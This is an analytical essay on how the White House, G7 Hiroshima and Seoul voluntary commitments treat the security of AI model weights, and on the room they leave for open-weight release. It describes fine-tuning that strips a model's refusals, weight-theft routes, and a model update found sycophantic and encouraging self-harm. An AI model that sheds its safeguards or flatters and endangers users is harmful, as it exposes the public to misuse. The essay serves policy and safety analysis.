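# Model weight security in voluntary AI commitments, and the room left for releasing weights openly

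## What model weights are, and how they leave a company

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model. Three voluntary texts published between July 2023 and May 2024 cover the protection of weights, among many other topics: the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul. Some AI developers guard their weights as their most valuable property, while others, of which Meta is the best known, let anyone download theirs. Both kinds of developer could accept the same commitments because two of the three texts protect only unreleased weights, and none gives concrete conditions for releasing them.

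### Why a copy is enough

A language model uses arithmetic to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The software splits the text into tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the model's weights, layer after layer, to compute a score for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the predictions slightly better. The weights store what the model has learned, and the developer can save them as a file.

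The weights file is worth more to a thief than anything else the company holds, because whoever steals it avoids the cost of training, which someone who stole only the training data would still have to pay. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND and now the standard reference in this field, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights and some computers, a thief needs only the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal.

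Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so at the frontier the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights.

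Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but training it on examples of compliance removes those refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the defences against this and found that dozens of training steps have been enough to undo most of them. The most durable defences that outside testers had checked lasted several hundred steps. Some newer methods hold for thousands, but even an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Separate filters that screen requests offer even less protection, because whoever runs the model can leave them switched off.

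Developers can partly address this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less to bring back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, this can work ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. However, Casper and colleagues describe a model trained without material on biological threats that still answered questions about them well when the researchers gave it a textbook or a scientific paper.

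Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of models whose weights are unpublished. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has never published, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. But a company that sells such a service can refuse a customer or shut down the altered model, which it cannot do when the weights are on someone else's computer.

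### Four ways out

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, without getting the weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models open source, but this is usually wrong. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a restrictive licence and come without their training code. Weights can also leave a company in ways other than publication, and the voluntary commitments were written largely with those in mind.

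Security staff worry most about theft by outsiders. RAND listed 38 methods in nine categories. Many are mundane, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve tapping cables, planting a job candidate or, in the extreme case, sending soldiers. An attacker can also train an imitation on the model's answers without taking the weights file. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

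An insider or a partner can also leak weights, using access they already have. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Contractors and suppliers extend access beyond a company's own staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, recounts how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April of that year through a third-party contractor's access. The commentary describes people using the model, and nothing in it suggests that the weights left the company.

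A developer can also share weights with selected outsiders, such as academics, auditors, or a customer that runs the model on its own machines. The developer consents, knows who the recipients are and can bind them by contract. In principle, it can even reverse the release if every recipient deletes every copy. Some developers use this as the first stage of a wider release, gradually enlarging the group while they watch for trouble. The security of the weights depends on the least careful recipient. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, meant for approved researchers, turned up online. RAND cites that case and another at the French company Mistral as leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Since both were leaks, they do not contradict the count of zero confirmed thefts.

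The last route is deliberate publication, the only one where the developer intends everybody to have the weights. The developer uploads them to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where students, hospitals, competitors, safety researchers and criminals can all download the same file. Casper and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found the new version sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has since drawn over 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

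Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Developers with opposite business models agree that releasing weights is irreversible. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", since a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, wrote in July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", in a statement that also denied it had ever sought a ban on open-weight models.

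The routes differ in whether the developer agreed and in who holds the weights afterwards, but once copies circulate the consequences are much the same. Nobody can recall the copies, the developer can no longer see what people do with them, and anyone with modest skill can train the safeguards away. A stolen model may be worse than a published one, because closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or licence to protect. A developer that plans to publish can also prepare, by filtering the training data or by attacking its own model first to see what a malicious user could make of it. OpenAI ran such an attack on gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The advantage of preparing is so far mostly theoretical, because Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported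 such a test before release.

### What guarding weights consists of

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of stored weights, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, a watch on every copy in the network, outside security reviews |
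| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers of defence |

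The first step is to limit access to the weights, but the experts disagreed about how far to go. Some held that weights are never secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface eases this conflict by letting engineers run experiments on the model through software that cannot read out the whole file.

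Serious efforts to detect insider threats begin at SL3, with manual checks on sensitive interactions and automatic alarms for unusual ones. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2, a respectable commercial standard, and still have no real defence against a disgruntled employee.

Secure storage means keeping few copies of the weights, in known places, under encryption. One forgotten copy on a less protected machine lets a thief bypass these protections. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, which makes them slow to steal if the storage system's outgoing bandwidth is limited. If its only outside connection carries one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte takes more than eleven days, and somebody may notice in that time. RAND's experts also disagreed strongly about limiting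 bandwidth this way. Some thought it incredibly useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought it both ineffective and crippling.

They disagreed more about the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would already stop everybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are best read as informed guesses. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

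*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, kept the scale's five levels for weights and added five more for the know-how behind a model. Know-how is harder to protect because it is spread across conversations, documents and people's memories, whereas a company can gather its weights in one place and secure them there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafted detailed requirements for the top level. They would confine weights to enclaves, each inside a single building on a network with no outside connection, where only signed code may run and large transfers travel on encrypted drives. The draft is meant to give companies the option of such protection by 2028 or 2029. It concedes that the rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which is a serious drawback for companies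 in a race. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) doubts that companies would accept this without help, because each further layer of security costs much more than the last, while the benefit goes mostly to society at large.

Estimates of companies' current security levels come from outsiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If either estimate is right, a determined state could probably break in.

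None of this applies to weights that a developer has published. RAND left them out of its study, reasoning that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. It added that a future model's risks should inform the decision whether to publish it.

### The three texts

The White House secured its commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) followed in May 2024, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Several of the companies were publishing weights before the Seoul summit. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, listed Llama 2, Google's Gemma, Stable Diffusion, Cohere's Aya and the Mistral models among the open models (CDT, 2024). The list also included two OpenAI models, the speech recogniser Whisper and the image-and-text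 model CLIP. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The last column of the table names only the main publishers.

| Text | Date | Sponsor | Who agreed | Publishers of weights among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July and 12 September 2023 | US government | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Meta, Google, Cohere, Nvidia, Stability; OpenAI (language models again since 2025) |
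| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 | No list of signatories at publication; the code addresses developers of advanced AI in general | No list to count from |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korea | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.AI); later joiners include Nvidia | Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, Nvidia; OpenAI (language models again since 2025) |

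## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven AI companies and published two documents about them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the eight numbered commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. A fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), summarises them for the public in looser language. When eight more companies joined in September, the administration issued a second fact sheet and a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). A company that breaks a commitment faces no penalty. The companies intend to keep all eight until regulations cover substantially the same issues.

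Commitment 3 covers model weights, and officials who discussed weights at the time were worried about theft. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis by Ee and O'Brien published by the research organisation GovAI, cites warnings from the head of the National Security Agency and the US cyberspace ambassador that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, then held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. None of the four was publishing the weights of its strongest models, so any release of those weights would have been the result of theft, a leak or a mistake.

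### Commitment 3, phrase by phrase

In commitment 3, the companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", a phrase repeated in the Seoul commitments ten months later. Because "invest" promises only effort, a company can keep this commitment even if its weights are stolen or leaked.

"Proprietary and unreleased" could cover only weights that are both proprietary and unreleased, or it could cover all proprietary weights and all unreleased ones. The difference matters for a model like Llama 2, because Meta had released its weights under its own licence three days before the announcement but still owned them. The narrower meaning is the right one, because in the paragraph below the heading the companies promise to protect "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope", without the word "proprietary".

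Neither version of the text defines "unreleased". The July document's scope clause lists GPT-4 among "currently released models", although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights, so "released" there means available for the public to use. If "unreleased" in commitment 3 meant not yet available for public use, a company could stop guarding a closed model's weights on the day it launched the product, which was presumably not the intent. The sensible reading is that the commitment protects weights until the developer publishes them.

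The commitment does not define "release", so it is unclear whether it still applies when a signatory shares weights only with approved researchers, as Meta did with the first LLaMA. If such sharing counts as release, the commitment lapses as soon as outsiders hold copies. If it does not, the company's promise to keep the weights in a secure environment also covers copies on university computers. The purpose of the commitment favours the second reading, but a company could cite the missing definition to defend the first.

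The commitment covers an open-weight model only until its release, so a company that plans to publish a model's weights has still promised to protect them during training and testing. This protection matters because a thief who got the weights early might have a version that the developer had not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer would also lose the chance to test the model and decide against publishing it. After the release, the commitment continues to apply to the developer's next model.

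The companies promise to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". The standard of protection therefore depends on each company's own practices. The insider threat programme, for example, must be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets. A company that protected its trade secrets badly could protect its weights equally badly without breaking the commitment.

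The standard also fits closed developers better than open ones. When someone steals a closed model's weights, the company loses money and the public faces a model without safeguards, so the company has a commercial reason to provide the security the public needs. A developer that plans to give its weights away next month loses much less from a leak, though the public's exposure is the same. Under Commitment 3, that developer is still expected to protect the weights as one of its most valuable assets.

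The remaining requirements concern access and storage. Companies will limit access to people "whose job function requires it". The document does not specify how many people that may be, and RAND's experts could not agree on a number either. Companies will also store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", but the document does not indicate what is appropriate. RAND's five security levels, which might have provided a measure, were published the following year. On that scale, the promise of a "robust" insider threat programme would point to SL3, where serious insider measures begin. The other requirements would be compatible with almost any level.

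The secure environment is meant to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". The word "unsanctioned" implies that some releases are sanctioned, and it is the only hint in commitment 3 that a company might publish its weights on purpose. But the text contains no test for a sanctioned release. It does not name a level of dangerous capability above which weights stay closed, or require the developer to find out what a malicious user could do with the model after fine-tuning. It does not ask for notice to the government, or even for a decision by a named senior person. Only the company can sanction a release, so publishing weights with its management's approval cannot breach commitment 3, however dangerous the model is.

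### The sentence in the fact sheet

A sentence in the July fact sheet describes weights as the most essential part of an AI system and reports that the companies agree it is vital that weights be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The White House's September fact sheet repeats the sentence, but neither version of the commitments contains it.

The sentence on releasing model weights is worded more weakly than the text around it. Each item in the fact sheet starts with what the companies "commit" to do, but in this sentence they "agree that it is vital", which records a shared opinion. The first condition, "when intended", rules out theft, leaks and errors, and every deliberate publication meets it. The second, "when security risks are considered", is stricter, because a company that uploaded a model without considering security would not meet it. However,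 a company can consider a risk, find it serious and publish anyway. The sentence does not specify how much consideration is enough or who should be able to see it.

The sentence is relevant even though it appears only in the press material. Its placement would matter a great deal in a contract, but neither document here is enforceable, and a journalist or a senator could hold a company to the fact sheet as easily as to the formal text. Readers have also treated the two documents as one. Ee and O'Brien, who read the announcement closely, attribute the words "only when intended" to the commitment itself.

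Ee and O'Brien counted the lack of detail about release decisions among the most notable omissions from the announcement, even with the sentence included. They observed that the seven companies differed substantially on whether to release models openly. Meta had opened some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. Supporters of open release argue that it makes developers accountable and lets many people look for faults, while supporters of controlled access worry about malicious users. Companies also have business incentives for either approach. The two researchers were not surprised that the companies had reached no consensus.

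The omission is easy to confirm from the text. Their explanation for it is inferred from the companies' known positions, but it is plausible. Any concrete condition for publishing weights would have constrained Meta and barely affected the closed developers, so Meta would have had good reason not to join.

### Which models the commitments cover

A model can also fall outside commitment 3 because of the scope clause, which applies wherever a commitment mentions particular models. In July, the clause limited those commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of models that a new one would have to surpass were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, plus DALL-E 2 for image generation. All five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon. In September, the administration changed the threshold to "the current most advanced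 model produced by the company making the commitment" and removed the separate threshold for image models.

Both versions cover only future models, so the promise to protect weights excluded the most valuable weights in the industry on the day of the announcement. If someone had stolen the weights of GPT-4 in August 2023, OpenAI would not have breached commitment 3, because GPT-4 was part of the frontier that later models had to exceed to be covered.

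Much depends on the word "current", which appears in both versions. It could refer to the date of signing or move along with the industry. On the moving interpretation, the two versions leave different gaps for a company that wants to publish a model:

| Model that a company wants to publish | July scope | September scope |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than anything that anyone has released | Covered | Covered, unless the company has built something stronger |
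| The company's own best, but weaker than a rival's released model | Not covered | Covered |
| Weaker than a model that the same company already sells | Not covered | Not covered |
| In existence when the company signed | Not covered | Not covered |

The July version therefore exempts any developer that stays slightly behind the leader, so a company could publish the weights of the second most powerful model in the world without triggering any model-specific commitment. This suited open-weight developers in 2023, whose models trailed the best closed ones. The September version closes this gap, but a company that sells a strong closed model and gives away a weaker one, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma, can still keep all its open releases out of scope. The stronger model need not be on sale, because the word "produced" also covers models that exist only inside the company.

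The September test compares each company's new models with that company's own best, which was a poor method if the aim was to catch dangerous models. It covers a small developer's slight improvement on its own modest best but excludes a leading developer's second-best model, which may be far more capable than anything the small developer will ever build.

If "current" means the date of signing, most of these gaps close with time, because newer models, including many small ones, have overtaken GPT-4 as it was in July 2023. The list of named models supports that reading. The phrase "industry frontier" supports a threshold that moves as models improve, because a frontier normally advances. Neither document explains how to judge whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, and in practice the company decides.

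It is also unclear whether the July or the September scope applies to the first seven signatories. The September fact sheet presents a second round of commitments from eight new companies, and the revised text does not mention the original seven. Going by these documents alone, Meta, Google and OpenAI made their commitments under the July scope, while Nvidia, Cohere and Stability made theirs under the September scope.

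### Testing and reporting

Because commitment 3 stops applying once the weights are public, the scope clause matters to an open-weight release mainly through two other commitments. Commitment 1 requires red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find out how it can go wrong. The companies promise a detailed programme of it, with independent experts taking part, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The testers must give significant attention to five areas:

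- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- hacking
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- the ability of a model to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Publishing the weights of a major new model is a public release on any reading, so commitment 1 requires the same tests from an open-weight developer as from a company opening a chat service. It does not require the developer to test what the model can do after someone has trained away its refusals, which is the test that matters most for weights anyone can download. The September text also softened the list of risks, which now need attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That qualification makes sense for a product with a known purpose but is hard to apply to an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the model decides how to use it.

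Ee and O'Brien thought it natural to assume that the test results would inform the decision to deploy, but they could find no formal process for this. The commitment does not require anyone to brief senior managers on the results before they decide. It also does not specify whether outside experts will test the final model or an earlier version that may still change. That gap is more serious for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall a faulty version.

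Commitment 6 requires public reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and its effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias. The company may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The report should also include the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", which is as close as the commitments come to a test for release. This wording implies that somebody decides whether a model is fit, but the commitment sets no standard for fitness and doesn't require the report to be published before the model is released. A report published on the same day as the weights can inform users, but it comes too late for anyone outside the company to object to the release.

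Commitment 4, under which companies reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems, fits open weights less well. According to the fact sheet, a reporting mechanism allows problems to be "found and fixed quickly" after release. Publishing weights makes faults easier to find because anyone can examine the model, but a fix reaches only users who download the new version.

### Scores for weight security

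Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first comprehensive check on the commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* By then the government had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody had withdrawn the companies' commitments. The researchers scored the fifteen signatories of 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. They used only what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at each company's flagship on that date. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

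Three of the indicators cover commitment 3. A company earned one point each for showing that it stores and handles weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the weights to staff who need it. General statements about cloud security did not count. Inflection got no credit for restricting access to its data and code because it had not mentioned weights. Nvidia also got no credit for the relevant security services it sells to customers, because it had not clearly disclosed that it uses them for its own models.

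The companies scored lower on weight security than on any other commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points out of three, and Amazon and Google earned one. The other eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. OpenAI had described secure research environments and an internal service that controls access to weights. Anthropic was the only company with evidence of an insider threat programme, but it missed the point for access because its policy did not specifically tie its access controls to weights.

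The paper by Wang and colleagues gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in the discussion of results. The scores support the 17% figure. Sixteen companies could each earn three points, one per indicator, for a total of 48. Five companies scored above zero and earned eight points between them, which is 16.7% of the total. An average of 22.9% would require eleven points. But the paragraph that gives this average also reports that eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks, so the other five could have earned at most two points each, or ten in total.

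The three extra points probably belong to Palantir. In the appendix to the full version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give Palantir all three weight security points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. But Palantir's published overall score is 36.7%, or 11 of 30 points, and its points in the appendix add up to 11 only if those three are left out. The correct average is therefore 17%.

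A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them. Apart from commitment 6, none of the promises obliged companies to publish anything about how they kept them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But they argue that some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves, because every indicator was met by at least one company. That is a fair argument for more openness, but the scores still measure disclosure rather than security, since a company can earn a point with a persuasive blog post and get a zero for excellent security it hasn't described publicly.

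The scores are hardest to interpret for companies whose flagship weights were already public. At least five of the eleven zeros belong to such companies: Meta (Llama 3.3), Nvidia (Nemotron-4 340B), IBM (Granite 3.0), Cohere (Command R+) and Stability (Stable Diffusion 3.5). By the end of 2024 anyone could download these models' weights, so a programme to keep insiders from leaking Llama 3.3, for example, would have served no purpose.

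The study handled a similar problem differently under Commitment 5, which concerns the labelling of AI-generated sound and images. Companies whose flagships produce neither generally received full marks by default, which helped to raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Under the same rule, the five open-weight flagships would have added fifteen points, and the average for weight security would have been 48% instead of 17%.

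A full score would be too generous, because it would credit the companies with guarding models about which they had disclosed almost nothing. Commitment 3 protects unreleased weights, and Meta and the others were presumably working on new models that they had not yet released. For an open-weight developer, the useful evidence would show how it protected weights in the months before each release, and a score for the published flagship is a poor guide to that.

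Still, a company with an open flagship model could score above zero. The researchers assigned Phi-4 to Microsoft, which has since published that model's weights too, and Microsoft earned two points for a statement about its general AI security practices, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Meta wrote a statement for the same summit but earned no points. According to Wang and colleagues, Meta did not specifically say it had security practices for the weights of its Llama models, and it expressed an intention to detect insider threats without showing that it had begun. The paper repeats this second reason word for word for the access indicator, which looks like a copying error. Meta's zero therefore partly reflects its own disclosures, since eighteen months after promising to guard unreleased weights, it had published less about how it did so than Microsoft had within a few months.

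Meta did much better on the commitments that govern a release. It earned two of three points for red-teaming, missing the third because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. It earned five of seven points for public reporting. The documentation for Llama 3.3 covered the model's abilities, limits, proper and improper uses, and safety evaluations, but it left out fairness and bias and described adversarial tests without giving their results. Overall, Meta scored 67%, the same as Amazon and above the average of 53%.

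Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, that companies be required to show publicly how they have kept them, and that each commitment fit the kind of company making it. Their example of a bad fit is extra security for weights at companies that largely do not develop models. They do not discuss open-weight developers here, but the recommendation applies at least as strongly to them. A commitment written for Meta would have to cover what the company does before it publishes a model and the reasons it might decide not to publish one.

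## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

While the White House was collecting commitments from individual companies, the G7 governments were writing guidance for every developer of advanced AI. Their Hiroshima AI Process, which began at the May 2023 summit in Japan, produced two texts. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains eleven short principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on 30 October 2023, expands them into eleven actions. The code is voluntary, and organisations should follow it in proportion to the risks. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but does not define them.

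Action 6 covers model weights. Much of its wording comes from commitment 3 of the White House text, but its main sentence on weights omits the word "unreleased".

### Action 6, sentence by sentence

The heading of Action 6 calls on organisations to "invest in and implement robust security controls". The heading of the White House commitment mentions only investing, but the text under it sets out concrete duties, such as limiting access to weights. The word "implement" therefore makes the G7 heading firmer but adds little substance. The G7 controls should cover physical security and apply "across the AI lifecycle", which includes the period after a model is deployed.

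The first sentence under the code's heading on security controls states that these "may include" securing model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The word "may" makes protecting weights only an example, and the guiding principles go no further. The rest of the list still matters to open-weight developers because many of them publish weights but keep their training code and data private, so they still have assets to protect after a release.

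The next sentence calls for an assessment of cybersecurity risks and for security that is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". This standard is as flexible as the White House one. A company that plans to publish a model next month could argue that little protection is appropriate in its circumstances.

Under the third sentence, which is the main one on weights, organisations should keep "the model weights of advanced AI systems" suitably secure in storage and in use, and restrict who can reach them. The measures should reduce the risk of unsanctioned release, a phrase from the White House text, and of "unauthorized access", which is new. An intruder who reaches the weights and runs or alters the model on the company's own machines has gained unauthorised access, even without taking a copy.

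Organisations should also have a process for managing vulnerabilities and review their security regularly to keep it at "a high standard". The last sentence calls for a robust programme to detect insider threats, "for example, by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". The White House phrase reappears here only as an example of a defence against insiders, and it does not narrow the earlier sentence about secure storage.

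### Whether Action 6 covers published weights

Read literally, the sentence on storage rules out open-weight release. It covers the weights of all advanced AI systems, and weights that anyone can download are not in an environment with limited access. The code uses the phrase "proprietary and unreleased" two sentences later, so a lawyer could argue that its omission from the storage sentence was deliberate. On this reading, the code is far stricter than the White House commitments.

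The alternative reading is that Action 6 protects weights only against people who lack the developer's permission. Its sentence on storage is meant to prevent unsanctioned release and unauthorised access, and neither occurs when a developer chooses to publish its weights. The code also never mentions open-weight or open-source models. Meta and Mistral both come from G7 countries, and governments that wanted to stop them from publishing weights are unlikely to have done so by leaving an adjective out of a paragraph on cybersecurity.

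The second reading is more convincing, so the wider wording does not prevent a developer from publishing weights. It does cover some models that the White House text did not clearly cover. A closed model already on sale is clearly included, because its weights belong to an advanced AI system whether or not they count as "unreleased". The code also covers models that existed when it appeared, such as GPT-4, which the White House scope clause excluded.

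The difference affects open-weight developers during a staged release, such as Meta's sharing of the first LLaMA model with approved researchers. The White House text leaves unclear whether protection continues after such sharing. Under Action 6 it does, because the weights still belong to an advanced system and access is still supposed to be limited. The developer should therefore make sure that recipients store the weights securely until it publishes them for everyone.

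### What the code contains on release decisions

The preamble comes closest to setting a condition for release. Under it, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", among other harms. Because this covers *ways* of deploying a system, it can apply to the choice between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. A model that is acceptable when offered through a service with filters and account bans may pose a substantial risk as a download. Commitment 3 of the White House text has no comparable condition, because it requires only the company's own approval for release.

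However, the code has no thresholds like those companies accepted in Seoul seven months later, and each organisation judges for itself whether a risk is substantial. The code's wording on crime is also weaker than that of the guiding principles, which warn against deploying systems in a way that would "enable criminal misuse". The code replaces "enable" with "promote". Publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking could easily enable crime, but it would be hard to show that the developer had promoted it. On terrorism, both texts use the same wording, with the verb "facilitate", which is much closer to "enable".

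Under Action 1, organisations should test their systems at several points, particularly before deployment, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The risks to examine largely match the White House list, with additions such as nuclear weapons, models that train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The results should "inform action to address the identified AI risks". Ee and O'Brien found no formal link between testing and deployment in the White House commitments. Action 1 provides a loose one, though the response could be anything from a warning label to a cancelled release.

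The code does not specify whether publishing weights counts as deployment, but Action 3 suggests that it does. It requires public reports on "all new significant releases", including the results of red-teaming done to judge a system's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage", and a model that anyone can download has moved beyond that stage. A developer could argue that it only uploads a file and that the people who run the model deploy it, but the argument is weak given this wording.

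Like the White House text, the code has no passage requiring developers to test what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned away its refusals. But the case for inferring such a requirement is better here. Testing and mitigation should keep systems from posing unreasonable risks "throughout their entire lifecycle", and the entry on weapons refers to lower barriers for non-state actors. Once weights are public, fine-tuning by strangers is a foreseeable part of that lifecycle. A developer that tests only the version with its refusals intact has left this part out, although it could still claim to have complied with the wording of Action 1.

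### Monitoring a model on other people's machines

Under Action 2, organisations should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment and take appropriate action. Suppose fraudsters use a model to write messages to their victims. If the model is closed, the developer can spot the misuse in its records, close the fraudsters' accounts, retrain the model and replace it for all users at once. If the fraudsters have downloaded the weights and run them on their own computers, the developer has no records of their use and cannot cut off their access.

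Some monitoring remains possible after an open release. Many open-weight developers also run their models as a service, and misuse there may indicate how downloaded copies are being misused, though a careful criminal would download the model to avoid being monitored. Developers can also examine the altered versions that people post on hosting sites and collect reports from users and researchers, which Action 2 encourages them to reward with prizes. Other companies that run the model for paying customers can monitor how those customers use it, and a developer could make this a condition of its licence.

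Acting on what the monitoring turns up is harder, because no correction, warning or takedown changes the copy the gang already has.

The qualifications in Action 2 leave room for releasing a model that the developer cannot monitor afterwards. Organisations should monitor "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk", and need to attend to patterns of misuse only "where appropriate". A lenient developer could conclude that monitoring is not appropriate where it is impossible, so that most of Action 2 no longer applies once the weights are published. A stricter one would reason that monitoring has to match the risk, and that it should therefore establish before release that the risk is low enough to do without monitoring. The stricter reading fits a code that covers the whole lifecycle, but it is an inference, and Action 2 contains no instruction to hold back a model that the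 developer will be unable to monitor.

### The OECD questionnaire

In the code, the G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. They asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to do this. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the request came under Italy's presidency that year. After the pilot, the OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations that commit to the code and complete a questionnaire appear on a public list, the code's closest equivalent to a list of signatories.

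The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has one question about weights. Organisations should describe how they protect their most valuable intellectual property, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights", and how they keep weights, algorithms, servers and datasets in a secure environment. The OECD included both phrases from Action 6 rather than choosing one. The question shares an answer box with four others on security, so a company can write several paragraphs without mentioning weights.

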